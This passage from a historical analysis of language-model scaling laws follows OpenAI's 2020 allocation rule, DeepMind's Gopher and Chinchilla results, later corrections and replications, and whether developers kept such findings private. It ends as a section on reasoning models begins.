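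Rae and colleagues cite a forecast that illustrates how well DeepMind kept Gopher secret, though they don't make that point. In September 2021, professional-style forecasters on a prediction platform expected AI to score, on average, 57% by June 2022 and 63% by June 2023 on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. Gopher, which DeepMind had finished training nine months before the forecast, scores 60%.

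### What Gopher showed about OpenAI's law

In December 2021, Rae and colleagues at DeepMind gave OpenAI generous credit for its scaling work. They wrote that two groups had "independently found" power laws linking loss to model size, one in recurrent networks and the other, Kaplan's, in Transformers. The citation for the first group appears only as a question mark, but the mention of recurrent networks suggests Baidu. "Independently" is too strong, given OpenAI's links to Baidu. Rae and colleagues also wrote that GPT-3 had then realised in practice the gains that the scaling work predicted.

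DeepMind trained six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. It followed OpenAI's example by training each one on 300 billion tokens, the number used for GPT-3. Keeping the amount of text fixed let the team isolate the effect of size, but it also meant that Gopher, the largest, got no more text than a model one six-thousandth its size.

When the team plotted loss against size on logarithmic axes, the models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters fell roughly on a straight line, but they reported that Gopher, with 280 billion, "noticeably deviates" from it. On WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, the published scores of the three middle-sized models imply an exponent of about −0.078, almost the same as OpenAI's −0.076. Extending that line to Gopher's size predicts a loss of about 1.79, but the actual loss was 2.09, which is 17% higher. The line fitted Gopher well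 on a collection of long books but badly on a set of news articles for summarising.

OpenAI's joint law for size and data predicted part of Gopher's shortfall. With 300 billion tokens, it predicts that the loss of a model of Gopher's size will be about 6% above the line fitted to smaller models, because the amount of text has begun to limit performance. That is about a third of the gap that DeepMind found on WikiText-103, though the joint law describes models trained until they stop improving, and Gopher probably was not. A planner who used the simpler law for size alone would have expected a considerably better model than the one DeepMind got.

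DeepMind had a private measurement, made at greater scale than anything OpenAI had published, that conflicted with the best-known scaling law. Rae and colleagues suggested that either Gopher had trained too little or the power law bends at this size, but their paper did not choose between the two explanations. Jordan Hoffmann, one of the six people who had designed the model, was by then leading the experiments that would decide between them.

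## DeepMind's Chinchilla, 2022: new fits to OpenAI's question

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that DeepMind had trained Gopher on far too little text, and that other developers had made the same mistake. They had returned to OpenAI's question of how to split a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens. OpenAI had recommended using most of any increase in compute for a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text.

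DeepMind's evidence came from over 400 Transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, each trained on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million.

### Three ways to find the best split

Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, because a model reaches a lower loss if its last adjustments are small. Hoffmann and colleagues lowered it to a tenth of its peak by the end of each run. When they planned a decline more than 25% longer than the run, the loss was clearly worse. A model stopped partway through a long schedule therefore does worse than one whose schedule was planned to end at that point.

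In the first method, they trained models of several sizes for four different lengths each, the longest 16 times the shortest. They smoothed the loss curves so that they could read off each run's loss at any amount of compute. Then, at each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and number of training tokens. On logarithmic axes, both the best size and the best number of tokens rose with compute along straight lines with slopes of 0.50.

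For the second method, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes on each. A larger model gets less text for the same budget. With 10²¹ operations, a model of 1 billion parameters can train on 167 billion tokens, but one of 10 billion can train on only 17 billion. Plotting final loss against size gives a U-shaped curve for each budget, with models that are too small on the left and models trained on too little text on the right. They fitted a parabola to each curve, took the bottom as the best size, and drew a line through the nine best sizes. This time the exponents were 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens.

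The third method fits a formula to all the final losses at once:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula has the same three terms as Rosenfeld's, where E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training text. Fitting gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a compute budget C = 6ND, loss is lowest when the number of parameters N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which is C^0.46, and the number of tokens D grows as C^0.54. Tokens grow faster because the data term shrinks more slowly with D than the model-size term does with N, so it takes a larger increase in tokens to reduce it by the same factor.

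| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Best model for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion parameters |
| U-shaped curve for each budget | 0.49 | 0.51 | about 61 billion |
| Formula for the loss | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion |
| OpenAI's 2020 rule | 0.73 | 0.27 | about 485 billion |

The first two methods used different training runs, so their agreement supports the result. The third reuses the final losses from those runs, so it checks the fitting but adds no new measurements. A later replication found an error in the third method.

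### Seventy billion parameters against 280 billion

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, a model four times the size. The extrapolation was risky because Chinchilla needed nearly 200 times the most compute used in the second method.

Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. On the MMLU exam questions it scored 67.6%, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Chinchilla's score was already higher than forecasters had expected for June 2023. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many researchers, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, on most of the tests they shared. Smaller models are also cheaper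 to adapt and run after training.

The comparison with Gopher is imperfect. DeepMind had also switched to a better version of the training algorithm and kept a more precise copy of the parameters, and these changes alone clearly helped in a trial on a model of 680 million parameters. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include passages from the tests, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on their language-modelling scores.

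A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. With a budget of 10²¹ operations, OpenAI's rule recommends about 4.7 billion parameters and DeepMind's first method about 2.9 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size with the same settings, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. Chinchilla showed that the advantage persisted at the scale of the largest models, but there were only two comparable runs at that scale and none in between.

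### Why OpenAI got a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate schedule. OpenAI had used one schedule for every model, with the learning rate declining over 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens, and had recorded the loss at points along the way. At 5 billion tokens the learning rate was still near its peak, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there, and short runs looked worse than they were. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the schedule hardly mattered for models trained until they stopped improving, but their allocation rule depends on models whose training stops well before that.

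This was a plausible explanation, but two groups tested it in 2024 and found that the schedule accounts for little of the gap.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement between OpenAI's and DeepMind's results to how OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI left out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in a model's vocabulary, because models of different depths then fell on one curve. The omission barely matters for a large model. But the smallest model in OpenAI's study, which has one layer and represents each token with eight numbers, has only 768 parameters by OpenAI's formula. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, its embedding table holds about 400,000 more. Leaving out the table makes small models look much smaller than they are and understates the compute needed to train them. As the compute budget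 grows, the best model gets larger and its counted size gets proportionally closer to its true size, so the best size seems to rise faster than it does.

Pearce and Song checked this by generating artificial loss curves from DeepMind's formula for 20 models in OpenAI's size range. When they left out the embedding parameters, the best size grew as C^0.74 or C^0.78, depending on which constants they used, close to OpenAI's C^0.73. They then trained five tiny models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 with the embedding parameters and 0.74 without them. Switching from a single schedule per model to several, as DeepMind had done, raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind's explanation predicts a fall. The five models were far too small to settle the matter alone, and Pearce and Song acknowledge that the two laboratories also used different text and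 vocabularies.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) did more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, roughly the scale OpenAI had used. They reproduced OpenAI's result, then corrected its method one step at a time. Their first target was 0.88, the exponent OpenAI had measured before adjusting for its large training batches.

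| Change to the method | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's setup, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the decline in learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Choose batch size and related settings for each model, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

OpenAI's estimate of compute left out the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary and is as large as the embedding table. OpenAI's warm-up, the start of training when the learning rate climbs from near zero, also took 1.57 billion tokens whatever the size of the model. At small budgets, the best run would otherwise have ended at about that point, so small models needed extra text to get past the warm-up. This made the need for text look high at small budgets and seem to grow slowly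 as budgets increased. DeepMind's remedy, matching the learning rate to the run, moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setup reached 0.50 without lowering the learning rate.

Porian and colleagues add that all these errors shrink as models grow. The last layer becomes a tiny part of the model, and a fixed warm-up becomes a small part of training. So a developer who had repeated OpenAI's measurement on bigger models, even with the same mistakes, would probably have got closer to DeepMind's answer. Google could have afforded to do that in 2020. Nobody published such a measurement for 26 months, which suggests that richer laboratories considered the allocation settled.

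### The error in the third fit

DeepMind's own fits also contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 study from Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues could not get the original data, so they reconstructed it from a chart in DeepMind's paper. The chart showed each training run as a dot, positioned by model size and compute and coloured by loss, and they converted the positions and colours back into numbers. This gave them 240 usable runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01.

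The published formula fitted these runs badly, for two reasons. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the text, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. More seriously, the program that searched for the best constants had stopped too soon. It was supposed to stop when further changes barely changed the total error, but DeepMind had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, so every improvement looked hundreds of times smaller than it was. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the paper's lead authors, confirmed this.

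One sign of the mistake was the range Hoffmann and colleagues reported for the exponent from their third method, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that justifying a range that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own fit gives α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, so the best model size grows as C^0.51 and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 70 in the original third fit. Chinchilla had a ratio of 20 because DeepMind had followed its other two methods. The corrected values are close to Liu and Gore's theoretical prediction that α and β are both 1/3 and the best size grows as the square root of compute.

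The faulty formula affected readers who relied on it more than it affected DeepMind. Besiroglu and colleagues list several later studies that used its constants, including work on balancing the cost of training a model against the cost of running it, and some of Epoch AI's own. A rival who read DeepMind's paper carefully would have seen that two methods and a working model supported 20 tokens per parameter, while the formula gave 70. To learn why they disagreed, the rival would have had to train its own models or reconstruct DeepMind's data.

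Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's table of models never match the counts given by a standard calculation from the models' listed dimensions. The two differ by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. Refitting with either set of counts, or with a third set that matches most of the table, gave an optimal ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter each time.

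Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters but left it constant across compute budgets, while random errors mostly widened the uncertainty. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters was worse, because it made the best ratio change as compute grew. Subtracting made larger budgets seem to need fewer tokens per parameter, which is the pattern OpenAI found after leaving out its embedding tables. The study reused Epoch AI's reconstructed runs, so it is evidence that the conclusion holds despite errors in those counts, but it isn't a new measurement.

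The second method also has a weakness, because its U-shaped curves are exact parabolas only when α and β are equal. Otherwise, the bottom of a fitted parabola sits slightly to one side of the true best size. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, applied the method to noise-free data generated from DeepMind's formula and got the right exponent but a constant that was off by about 4%. On real data the problem was worse because many runs were badly placed around the minimum. When they extrapolated the Chinchilla data to Chinchilla's own budget, the method gave a split that wasted 38% of the compute, judged by the fitted formula. Filtering out badly placed runs cut the waste to 12.5%.

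Newer data cast doubt on the constant ratio. *Skaling* (2026) reports that the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute rises, roughly as C^−0.15. That implies a best model size growing as about C^0.57, which is between DeepMind's 0.50 and OpenAI's 0.73 and matches the exponent that follows from OpenAI's joint law of 2020. At 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about ten times beyond the data, the new fits give a best ratio of 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while a Chinchilla-type formula fitted to the same data gives about 380. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) compares that type of formula with one that includes batch size, and finds that they agree on the best model size only over a narrow range of compute. DeepMind's ratio of 20 is well supported near the scale where it was tested, but DeepMind's exponent is less certain, and a developer using ten or a hundred times as much compute would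 need new measurements.

### What doubling a model requires

Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind each published a relation between model size and data. One way to compare these relations is by how much the amount of text increases when model size doubles.

| Source | What the researchers held fixed | Text needed for a model twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, word models | The amount of text | about 2.7 times |
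| Kaplan and colleagues, avoiding a shortage of text | The model | about 1.7 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, allocation rule | Compute | about 1.3 times |
| Komatsuzaki | Compute | 2 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Compute | 2 times |

These figures follow from the exponents. Under OpenAI's allocation rule, for example, training text grows as C^0.27 and model size as C^0.73, where C is training compute. Text therefore grows as size to the power 0.27/0.73, or about 0.37, so doubling the model's size multiplies the text by 2^0.37, or about 1.3.

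Baidu had looked for the best model for a given amount of text, with no limit on compute, so its 2.7 is not an estimate of DeepMind's 2. The table therefore doesn't show Baidu and OpenAI missing on opposite sides of DeepMind's result. Using Baidu's figure to plan a run on a fixed compute budget would have misapplied it.

Only Komatsuzaki's entry, OpenAI's allocation rule and DeepMind's answer the same question. In June 2019, Komatsuzaki correctly proposed increasing tokens in proportion to parameters, but recommended about 5 tokens per parameter, a quarter of DeepMind's figure.

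### An independent estimate of a borrowed question

Hoffmann and colleagues used their own models, chips and text, and did their own fits. They also seem to have arrived at their formula independently, although it matches Rosenfeld's. They derived it from a standard argument in learning theory, which splits a model's error into the error no predictor could avoid, the error added by the network's limited size, and the error added by limited training. Rosenfeld had instead combined two patterns seen in training runs.

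The Chinchilla paper doesn't cite Rosenfeld, Baidu or Komatsuzaki, but DeepMind's researchers may still have known of their work. The Gopher paper, which several of them had written three months earlier, mentions power laws found in recurrent networks, probably Baidu's. OpenAI's paper, which they knew thoroughly, cites all three.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" credits Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI with first showing a predictable relationship between model size and loss over many orders of magnitude. It also takes from them the assumption that the best model size follows a power law in compute. DeepMind's researchers compare their exponents with OpenAI's and train a model of the size OpenAI would have recommended, to show that their own choice of size does better.

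DeepMind's result is therefore an independent estimate but not an independent discovery. Its measurements were new and contradicted the result the team had started from, so they are strong evidence about neural networks but weak evidence about what DeepMind would have known without OpenAI's paper. Without that paper, DeepMind would still have had to choose a model size for training runs costing millions of dollars, and Gopher's disappointing loss would still have been puzzling. But OpenAI had supplied the question, the method of fitting lines through many small runs, and the wrong answer that made the study worth doing.

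### A published rule that pointed the wrong way

If OpenAI's allocation rule was wrong, publishing it may have slowed down the rivals who believed it, contrary to the usual assumption that publishing a result helps competitors.

Some researchers think the effect was large. Porian and colleagues write that OpenAI's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Pearce and Song write that the difference between the two rules led developers to use "vast amounts of compute" inefficiently. The training runs of the period look consistent with these claims. GPT-3, Gopher and Jurassic-1, a model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, were each trained on 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on 270 billion, though their sizes ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters.

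*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests measuring the mistake by assuming DeepMind's formula is correct and calculating how much less compute a better split would have needed to reach the same loss. The last column here shows the results with Epoch AI's corrected constants. The final two rows are hypothetical models with GPT-3's compute budget.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute used, relative to the best split |
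|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.6 times |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 2.0 times |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 2.9 times |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 1.7 times |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.0 times |
| OpenAI's rule, followed exactly | about 310 billion | about 170 billion | 0.5 | 2.9 times |
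| Komatsuzaki's ratio | about 100 billion | about 500 billion | 5 | 1.2 times |

These figures are rough because they extrapolate the formula far beyond the runs it was fitted to. The formula was also least accurate for models trained on very few tokens per parameter. Their real losses were higher than it predicted, so the largest penalties may be underestimates. DeepMind's original, faulty constants would put GPT-3's figure at about 2.4 instead of 1.6, which partly explains why early estimates of Chinchilla's benefit were higher.

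If a developer's compute doubles every year, using twice as much as it needs sets it back a year. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million. At that cost, a better split of compute between model size and training data would have saved nearly $5 million.

But it's less clear how much of the waste OpenAI's scaling paper caused. Only Megatron-Turing NLG is close to the size the rule recommends for its budget. GPT-3 was a little over half the recommended size, and Gopher and PaLM were also much smaller than recommended. Gopher's and PaLM's developers may have been copying GPT-3's shape or building the largest model their engineers could manage, in which case they would have done much the same if OpenAI had published GPT-3 and kept the scaling paper private.

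Without OpenAI's paper, rivals might still have chosen poor ratios of tokens to parameters. Google's record before the paper is mixed. The largest T5 model had 4.5 times as many tokens per parameter as DeepMind recommended, and Meena had nearly 200 times as many. T5's error was smaller than that of Google's later PaLM, whose ratio was 14 times too low. The best public advice was Komatsuzaki's. Following it would have required only about a sixth more compute than the ideal, but few people with large budgets seem to have noticed it, and OpenAI's better-tested rule gave them less reason to look.

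There's no sign that OpenAI misled its rivals deliberately, and it gained no advantage from doing so, because it made the same mistake with GPT-3. Any harm to rivals also has to be weighed against whatever the paper did to persuade them to scale at all. A laboratory that spends ten times as much on training because it believes in scaling, and wastes half of it, still ends up with a far better model than if it had never started. The wrong rule mattered most for developers that had already decided to build a very large model, as DeepMind had by 2020. They had less to gain from the news that scaling worked and the most to lose from a bad split, so OpenAI's paper may have done them more harm than good until they measured the split for themselves.

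## Private and repeated fits by other developers

Nobody published a correction to OpenAI's allocation rule between January 2020 and March 2022, but a developer may have found one privately. That developer could have trained better models for the same money while competitors built theirs too large, so it would have had a good reason not to publish.

### What OpenAI may have known in 2021

The best-known hint concerns OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, answered questions in September 2021 at an online meetup of about 250 people, most of them from the forum LessWrong. According to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI*, Altman said that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need significantly more compute. He expected the gains to come mainly from better data, better algorithms and more precise fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to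 particular uses.

If the report is right, Altman was describing a plan close to what DeepMind recommended six months later and far from OpenAI's own 2020 paper. If OpenAI had planned to use ten times GPT-3's compute, for example, scaling up by the exponent in its 2020 paper would have given a model 5.4 times as large as GPT-3, with about 940 billion parameters. At DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the best model would have had about 160 billion, slightly fewer than GPT-3.

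But OpenAI could have arrived at that plan without refitting anything. It was selling access to GPT-3 by then, and a larger model costs more every time a customer uses it. GPT-3's training had also stopped before one full pass through the text OpenAI had collected, so its developers could reasonably have guessed that longer training would help. Some of the extra compute might have been meant for fine-tuning or handling longer passages, which Altman also mentioned.

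The record of Altman's remarks is poor. There was no recording, and The Decoder relied on a summary that a user had posted on LessWrong, which was taken down at Altman's request. At least one attendee complained that the notes misrepresented him. In *Sam Altman Q and A Notes Aftermath*, a LessWrong discussion of whether to restore the notes, one contributor guessed that Altman wanted to stop people reading too much into small details. He might have asked for their removal whether they were accurate or garbled, so the request isn't evidence that they contained a secret. According to the summary, Altman also said that GPT-4 would handle only text, but the model OpenAI released in 2023 accepted images as well, so either the plan changed or the notes were wrong.

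The Decoder reported the remarks before DeepMind's paper existed, when nobody had a reason to claim the result, so they are better evidence than a recollection from 2023 would be. They are fair evidence that OpenAI did not intend to follow its own rule, but weak evidence that it had measured a better one.

The stronger claim, that OpenAI had the result and withheld it, is based on rumour. It appears in The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, a 2022 interview with a master's student at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Caballero recalled somebody on the chat server of EleutherAI, an open research group, saying that Altman had said the same thing six months earlier and that OpenAI "just didn't put it in a paper". Caballero and the interviewer were both referring to the same question session, so the interview is not a second source. The part about a missing paper was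 a commenter's inference.

A training run that began before DeepMind's paper came out in March 2022 and used about 20 tokens per parameter would be much better evidence than anyone's notes that OpenAI had found the ratio independently. The published facts about GPT-4 don't establish either point. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, five months after the paper, and its report on the model left out the number of parameters and tokens.

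Whatever OpenAI knew, the hint did little for its competitors, although about 250 people heard it and anybody could read it in the news. A month later Microsoft and Nvidia announced a model with 530 billion parameters, and Google followed in April 2022 with PaLM, which had 540 billion. The developers had probably fixed both designs before the meetup. Still, a remark about model size is easy to dismiss when no curve supports it, particularly if it contradicts a paper in which the same company published many curves.

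### Rumours about Google, and what Anthropic already had

Caballero also said he had heard that Google had language models far bigger than GPT-3 that it left out of its papers, but he declined to name his source. If true, this is evidence against private knowledge of the Chinchilla result, because a company that knew smaller models trained on more text were better would have had little reason to build bigger ones. The interviewer mentioned another rumour, that Google had reproduced GPT-3 within a few months, but was not sure what to make of it. PaLM's 1.4 training tokens per parameter are better evidence of what Google's planners believed than either rumour.

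Caballero also said in the interview that DeepMind had finished training both Gopher and Chinchilla a year before their papers appeared. That is true of Gopher, but no dated document supports it for Chinchilla, and Caballero may have extended what he knew about one model to the other. If it were true of Chinchilla, DeepMind would have had the Chinchilla result by the spring of 2021 and said nothing while its sister company prepared PaLM. DeepMind's Gopher paper of December 2021 would also have left open a question that its researchers could already answer.

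Anthropic, by contrast, did not need to learn about scaling from anyone's paper, because Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, who had all worked on OpenAI's scaling paper, were among those who left to found the company in 2021. Caballero reported Kaplan as saying that Google and Amazon had at least ten times as much compute as OpenAI or Anthropic, but divided it among many teams instead of putting it into one big run. The remark is second-hand and flattering to Kaplan's side. It concerns willingness to commit compute to a single run, and does not suggest that Anthropic had a better allocation rule than the one its founders had published.

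### Why developers measured again

Google announced PaLM 2, its next large language model after PaLM, in May 2023. The model's technical report describes repeating DeepMind's second method, the one with the U-shaped curves, with budgets of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations. The largest budget was about 300 times DeepMind's largest for that method. Like DeepMind, the team concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The report adds that the size with the lowest loss is not always the best on a given task, and that training speed and the time needed to answer users also affect the choice of size.

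Google acted on the result by making the largest PaLM 2 considerably smaller than the largest PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, and training it with more compute. The change came within about 13 months of DeepMind's paper, which is strong evidence that Google's language team had not known the result before. It is weaker evidence that the team learned it from the paper, since DeepMind belonged to the same parent company and could have told Google directly.

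In January 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described its own fits in a report on its first general language models. The team was concerned that OpenAI and DeepMind had reached different results, and suspected that the choice of text and training settings was partly responsible. It ran the same kind of experiment on three collections of text. It also replaced the number of parameters with the number of operations the model performs per token, excluding the embedding table. Li and colleagues justify such a measure by pointing out that the usual estimate of training compute, 6ND, ignores computation that grows with the length of the passage a model reads at once.

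Meta fitted its own scaling laws for Llama 3, which it described in July 2024. It said that published laws predicted loss but not scores on particular tests, and that researchers had fitted them on small computing budgets. Meta's experiments used budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations. For a planned budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵, Meta's fit gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, about 41 tokens per parameter. Meta trained a model of 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

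| Fit | Exponent of best model size against compute | Growth in model size with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.73 | 5.4 times |
| DeepMind, 2022, second method | 0.49 | 3.1 times |
| Google, PaLM 2, 2023 | about 0.50 | 3.2 times |
| DeepSeek, 2024, its own training mix | 0.52 | 3.3 times |
| DeepSeek, 2024, Chinese text | 0.45 | 2.8 times |
| DeepSeek, 2024, web pages like those OpenAI used | 0.58 | 3.8 times |
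| Meta, Llama 3, 2024 | 0.46 | 2.9 times |
| *Skaling*, 2026 | 0.57 | 3.7 times |

DeepSeek's three rows are the most informative, because the same team used the same method and only the text differed. On web pages resembling OpenAI's, the exponent moved towards OpenAI's value, but less than half the way. A small difference in the exponent produces a large difference in model size over a long extrapolation. If compute rises a thousandfold, the best model size grows about 22 times for Chinese text and about 54 times for the web pages.

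### How much a published constant saves

A developer that copied the wrong one of those two exponents and ended up with a model 2.4 times too large would waste roughly 30% of its compute, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula from Besiroglu and colleagues. That is a lot of money on a large run, but far less than the gap in model size suggests, because the U-shaped curves are shallow near the bottom.

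At DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, Meta's compute budget for Llama 3 would have produced a model of about 560 billion parameters instead of 405 billion. The corrected formula favours the larger size by about 6% of the compute, while Meta's own fit favours the smaller. Six percent of Llama 3's budget is about seven times the compute used to train GPT-3, whereas ten trial runs at the top of Meta's range would have used about 0.3% of the budget. A developer of that size gains from running its own fit even if it expects only a small correction, and the result applies to its own data and design.

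Published constants are also hard to reuse. Of the 51 scaling papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 23 did not describe how they fitted the curve, and 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or compute. Only 19 provided analysis code. Most of the papers that reported the number of data points used fewer than 50. Most papers also trained no model larger than a billion parameters, and only 13 trained one larger than 2 billion. Li and colleagues found no agreement on how far beyond its data a fitted law stays accurate.

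The constants depend on several things that would differ between a rival and the laboratory that published them. Text quality and repeated use of the same text can change both the exponent and the coefficients. Li and colleagues also list the learning rate schedule and the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes in the parameters. A new design may need a different formula. Researchers studying sparse models, for example, have added terms for the number of separate blocks in the model or the share of it that is inactive. The range of sizes tried also matters, because developers can't find the best ratio of tokens to parameters if their experiments never include it.

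The published numbers were therefore most useful to people who lacked the compute to run their own experiments. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, those who relied on DeepMind's faulty formula include a blogger who argued in a popular post that developers might run out of text, and Epoch AI researchers who estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could replace human researchers. Another Epoch researcher used the values to predict benchmark scores. These people were making forecasts, and their errors did not spoil anyone's training run.

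### What the refits took from the papers

The fact that other developers refit scaling laws themselves suggests that a published method helps competitors more than a published constant does. Google, DeepSeek and Meta all followed DeepMind in looking for the best model size at a fixed compute budget. They then plotted the best size against compute on logarithmic axes and drew a line, as OpenAI had done before DeepMind. DeepSeek and Meta did not have to discover for themselves that the ratio of tokens to parameters was worth weeks of an expensive team's time. All three developers found that the best size grows roughly as the square root of compute, which is good evidence about neural networks, but they did not discover this independently.

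A competitor that heard "the best model size depends on compute, and OpenAI's rule was wrong" could quickly find its own numbers by training a few dozen small models, without seeing DeepMind's constants. Keeping the fitted values secret would have protected very little. To slow a rival down, DeepMind would also have had to hide the conclusion, but its researchers were free to change jobs. According to Caballero, by the spring of 2022 three startups founded by people from Google and DeepMind had each raised more than $60 million to build large language models, and one of the founders had led DeepMind's scaling team.

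Komatsuzaki proposed growing tokens and parameters together in 2019. The experiment was cheap, but no developer with a large budget is known to have repeated it before DeepMind. Caballero's history shows how this can happen. He heard about Baidu's paper in 2017, at a talk where Ian Goodfellow was enthusiastic about it, but then stopped paying attention. Komatsuzaki told him in 2019 that scaling would "take over everything", and he says he caught on early only when OpenAI's work made the subject popular again. Caballero makes a living as an enthusiast for scaling and gains nothing by admitting that he ignored it for two years, so his account is fairly believable.

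### Compute, shared technique and firm-specific skill

If each developer has to find its own constants, some may be much better at it than others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Then they fitted

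log-odds of a correct answer = constant + b × log(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The period effect captures improvements that all developers share, and the company effect captures what one firm does consistently better than others with the same compute. The remainder is specific to a single model.

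A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%. Shared progress over the whole period had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Across all the models, compute explained 32% of the differences in score, company effects explained 14% to 18% in the main comparisons, and nearly half was specific to individual models. Compute mattered far more at the frontier, where it accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last, as the compute behind the best model grew almost 5,000-fold.

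These figures give a rough estimate of how much the mistake in OpenAI's allocation rule mattered. GPT-3 used about 1.6 times as much compute as it would have needed with the best split. Based on the regression, 1.6 times the compute raises a score of 50% to about 54%. That gain is useful, but a developer could get the same gain by spending somewhat more on compute, and frontier developers were increasing their compute by much larger factors.

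The company effects are harder to interpret. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. But Microsoft's small Phi models learned partly from text generated by larger models, whose training compute isn't included in Phi's total. Some of Microsoft's apparent advantage is therefore probably other companies' compute. Efficiency also varied among models from the same company. After allowing for company and date, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of that gap is due to specialisation, but it also suggests that a firm can't count on getting its best efficiency every time.

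Smaller developers content to trail the leaders can save far more compute by learning better methods than by copying an allocation rule. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period. The study does not establish whether those methods spread through papers, people changing jobs, or imitation of released models.

Compute explains nearly everything in the frontier figures, but that doesn't show that papers hardly matter, because the regression takes each model's compute as given. If a published curve persuaded a company to spend ten times as much, the whole improvement would appear under compute and none under shared progress. The data also begin seven months after DeepMind's paper and more than two years after the GPT-3 paper, so every developer in the sample could already have read both.

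## Reasoning models, 2024–2025: a scaling plot published without the method

In January 2020 OpenAI published formulas and left rivals to guess what it would build with them. In September 2024 it announced its o1 model with two charts of accuracy rising with compute, but gave no formula, no amounts of compute and very little about the method. By late January 2025 two Chinese developers had described in detail how they built similar models. The case shows how far rivals can get when they learn that a regularity exists but have to work out the rest themselves.

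### Compute for practice and compute for thinking

o1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long series of intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. Developers can spend extra compute on such a model while training it or while using it.

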